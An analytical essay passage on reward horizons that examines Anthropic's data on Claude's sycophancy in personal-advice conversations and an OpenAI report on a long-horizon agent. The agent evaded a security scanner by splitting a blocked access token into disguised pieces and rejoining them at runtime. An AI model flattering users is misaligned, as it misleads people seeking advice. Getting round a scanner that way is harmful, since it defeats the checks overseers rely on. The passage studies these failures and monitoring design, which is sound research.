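Real users also disagree with chatbots, though rarely with the persistence of SPINE's simulated user. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on a personal decision. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. (With pushback in roughly 15% of conversations, these rates imply an overall figure nearer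 10%, so the published numbers may not all cover the same sample.)

The doubling fits the laboratory results, but pushback may not have caused all of it. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that criterion only if someone challenges it. Conversations with pushback may also be longer, which gives Claude more chances to be sycophantic. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because users have little reason to object to a chatbot that has agreed with them from the start.

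Sycophancy was most common in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, and relationships, at 25%. Anthropic notes that users pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. This explains very little of the difference. If relationship conversations had the same rates as the whole sample, the expected figure would be

$$0.21\times 18\%+0.79\times 9\%\approx 10.9\%,$$

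which is far below 25%. Claude must also have been more sycophantic about relationships at a given level of pushback, perhaps because it heard only one side of the story.

Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. This appears to be turn-level reward, although Anthropic does not say whether later turns counted toward the grade. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing old conversations about relationships, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics.

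The result is encouraging for developers who want to reduce sycophancy without lengthening the horizon. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it cannot make causal claims about the new training data. The same problem affects any comparison of successive releases, including OpenAI's. Company data can show how often a failure occurs among real users and whether a new model does better on a fixed test. To attribute the difference to the horizon, a company would have to give users two versions whose training differed only in the horizon. OpenAI and Anthropic have the users and the computing power for such a trial, but neither has published one.

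Conversation logs also usually don't record what happens after the advice is given. A log can show that Claude endorsed a user's plan to leave a partner, but usually not whether the user left or was happy with the decision. To reward advice for its real results, a company would have to contact users afterwards. Anthropic suggests follow-up interviews for its research.

### An agent that kept trying

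The most relevant company report for agents is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one task, a security scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never read the whole token. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents.

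Disguising a token closely resembles the compressed ransomware example in Farquhar and colleagues' argument for MONA. The disguise leads to reward only when a later step succeeds, so myopic training would reinforce it only if an overseer approved of it.

However, OpenAI does not say how it rewarded the model or how many earlier actions each reward covered. "Long-horizon" in the title describes how long the model can work, and a model trained with a separate score for each action could still work for days. The new model was also better at finding weaknesses than earlier models were. It may have evaded the scanner because it was able to work out how, even if training never rewarded that kind of evasion.

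OpenAI concludes that monitors must examine whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable alone. The token case illustrates this imperfectly, because the model wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner. An overseer who read those comments could have rejected the step without waiting for the outcome, as MONA requires. This would have been harder if the model had not disclosed its intent.

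OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long stretches of work, and that training a new model to remember them kept it within those instructions for longer. Short training tasks may give a model little practice at this. But a developer could provide that practice without a longer reward horizon, by putting an instruction at the start of a very long history and scoring only whether the next action obeys it.
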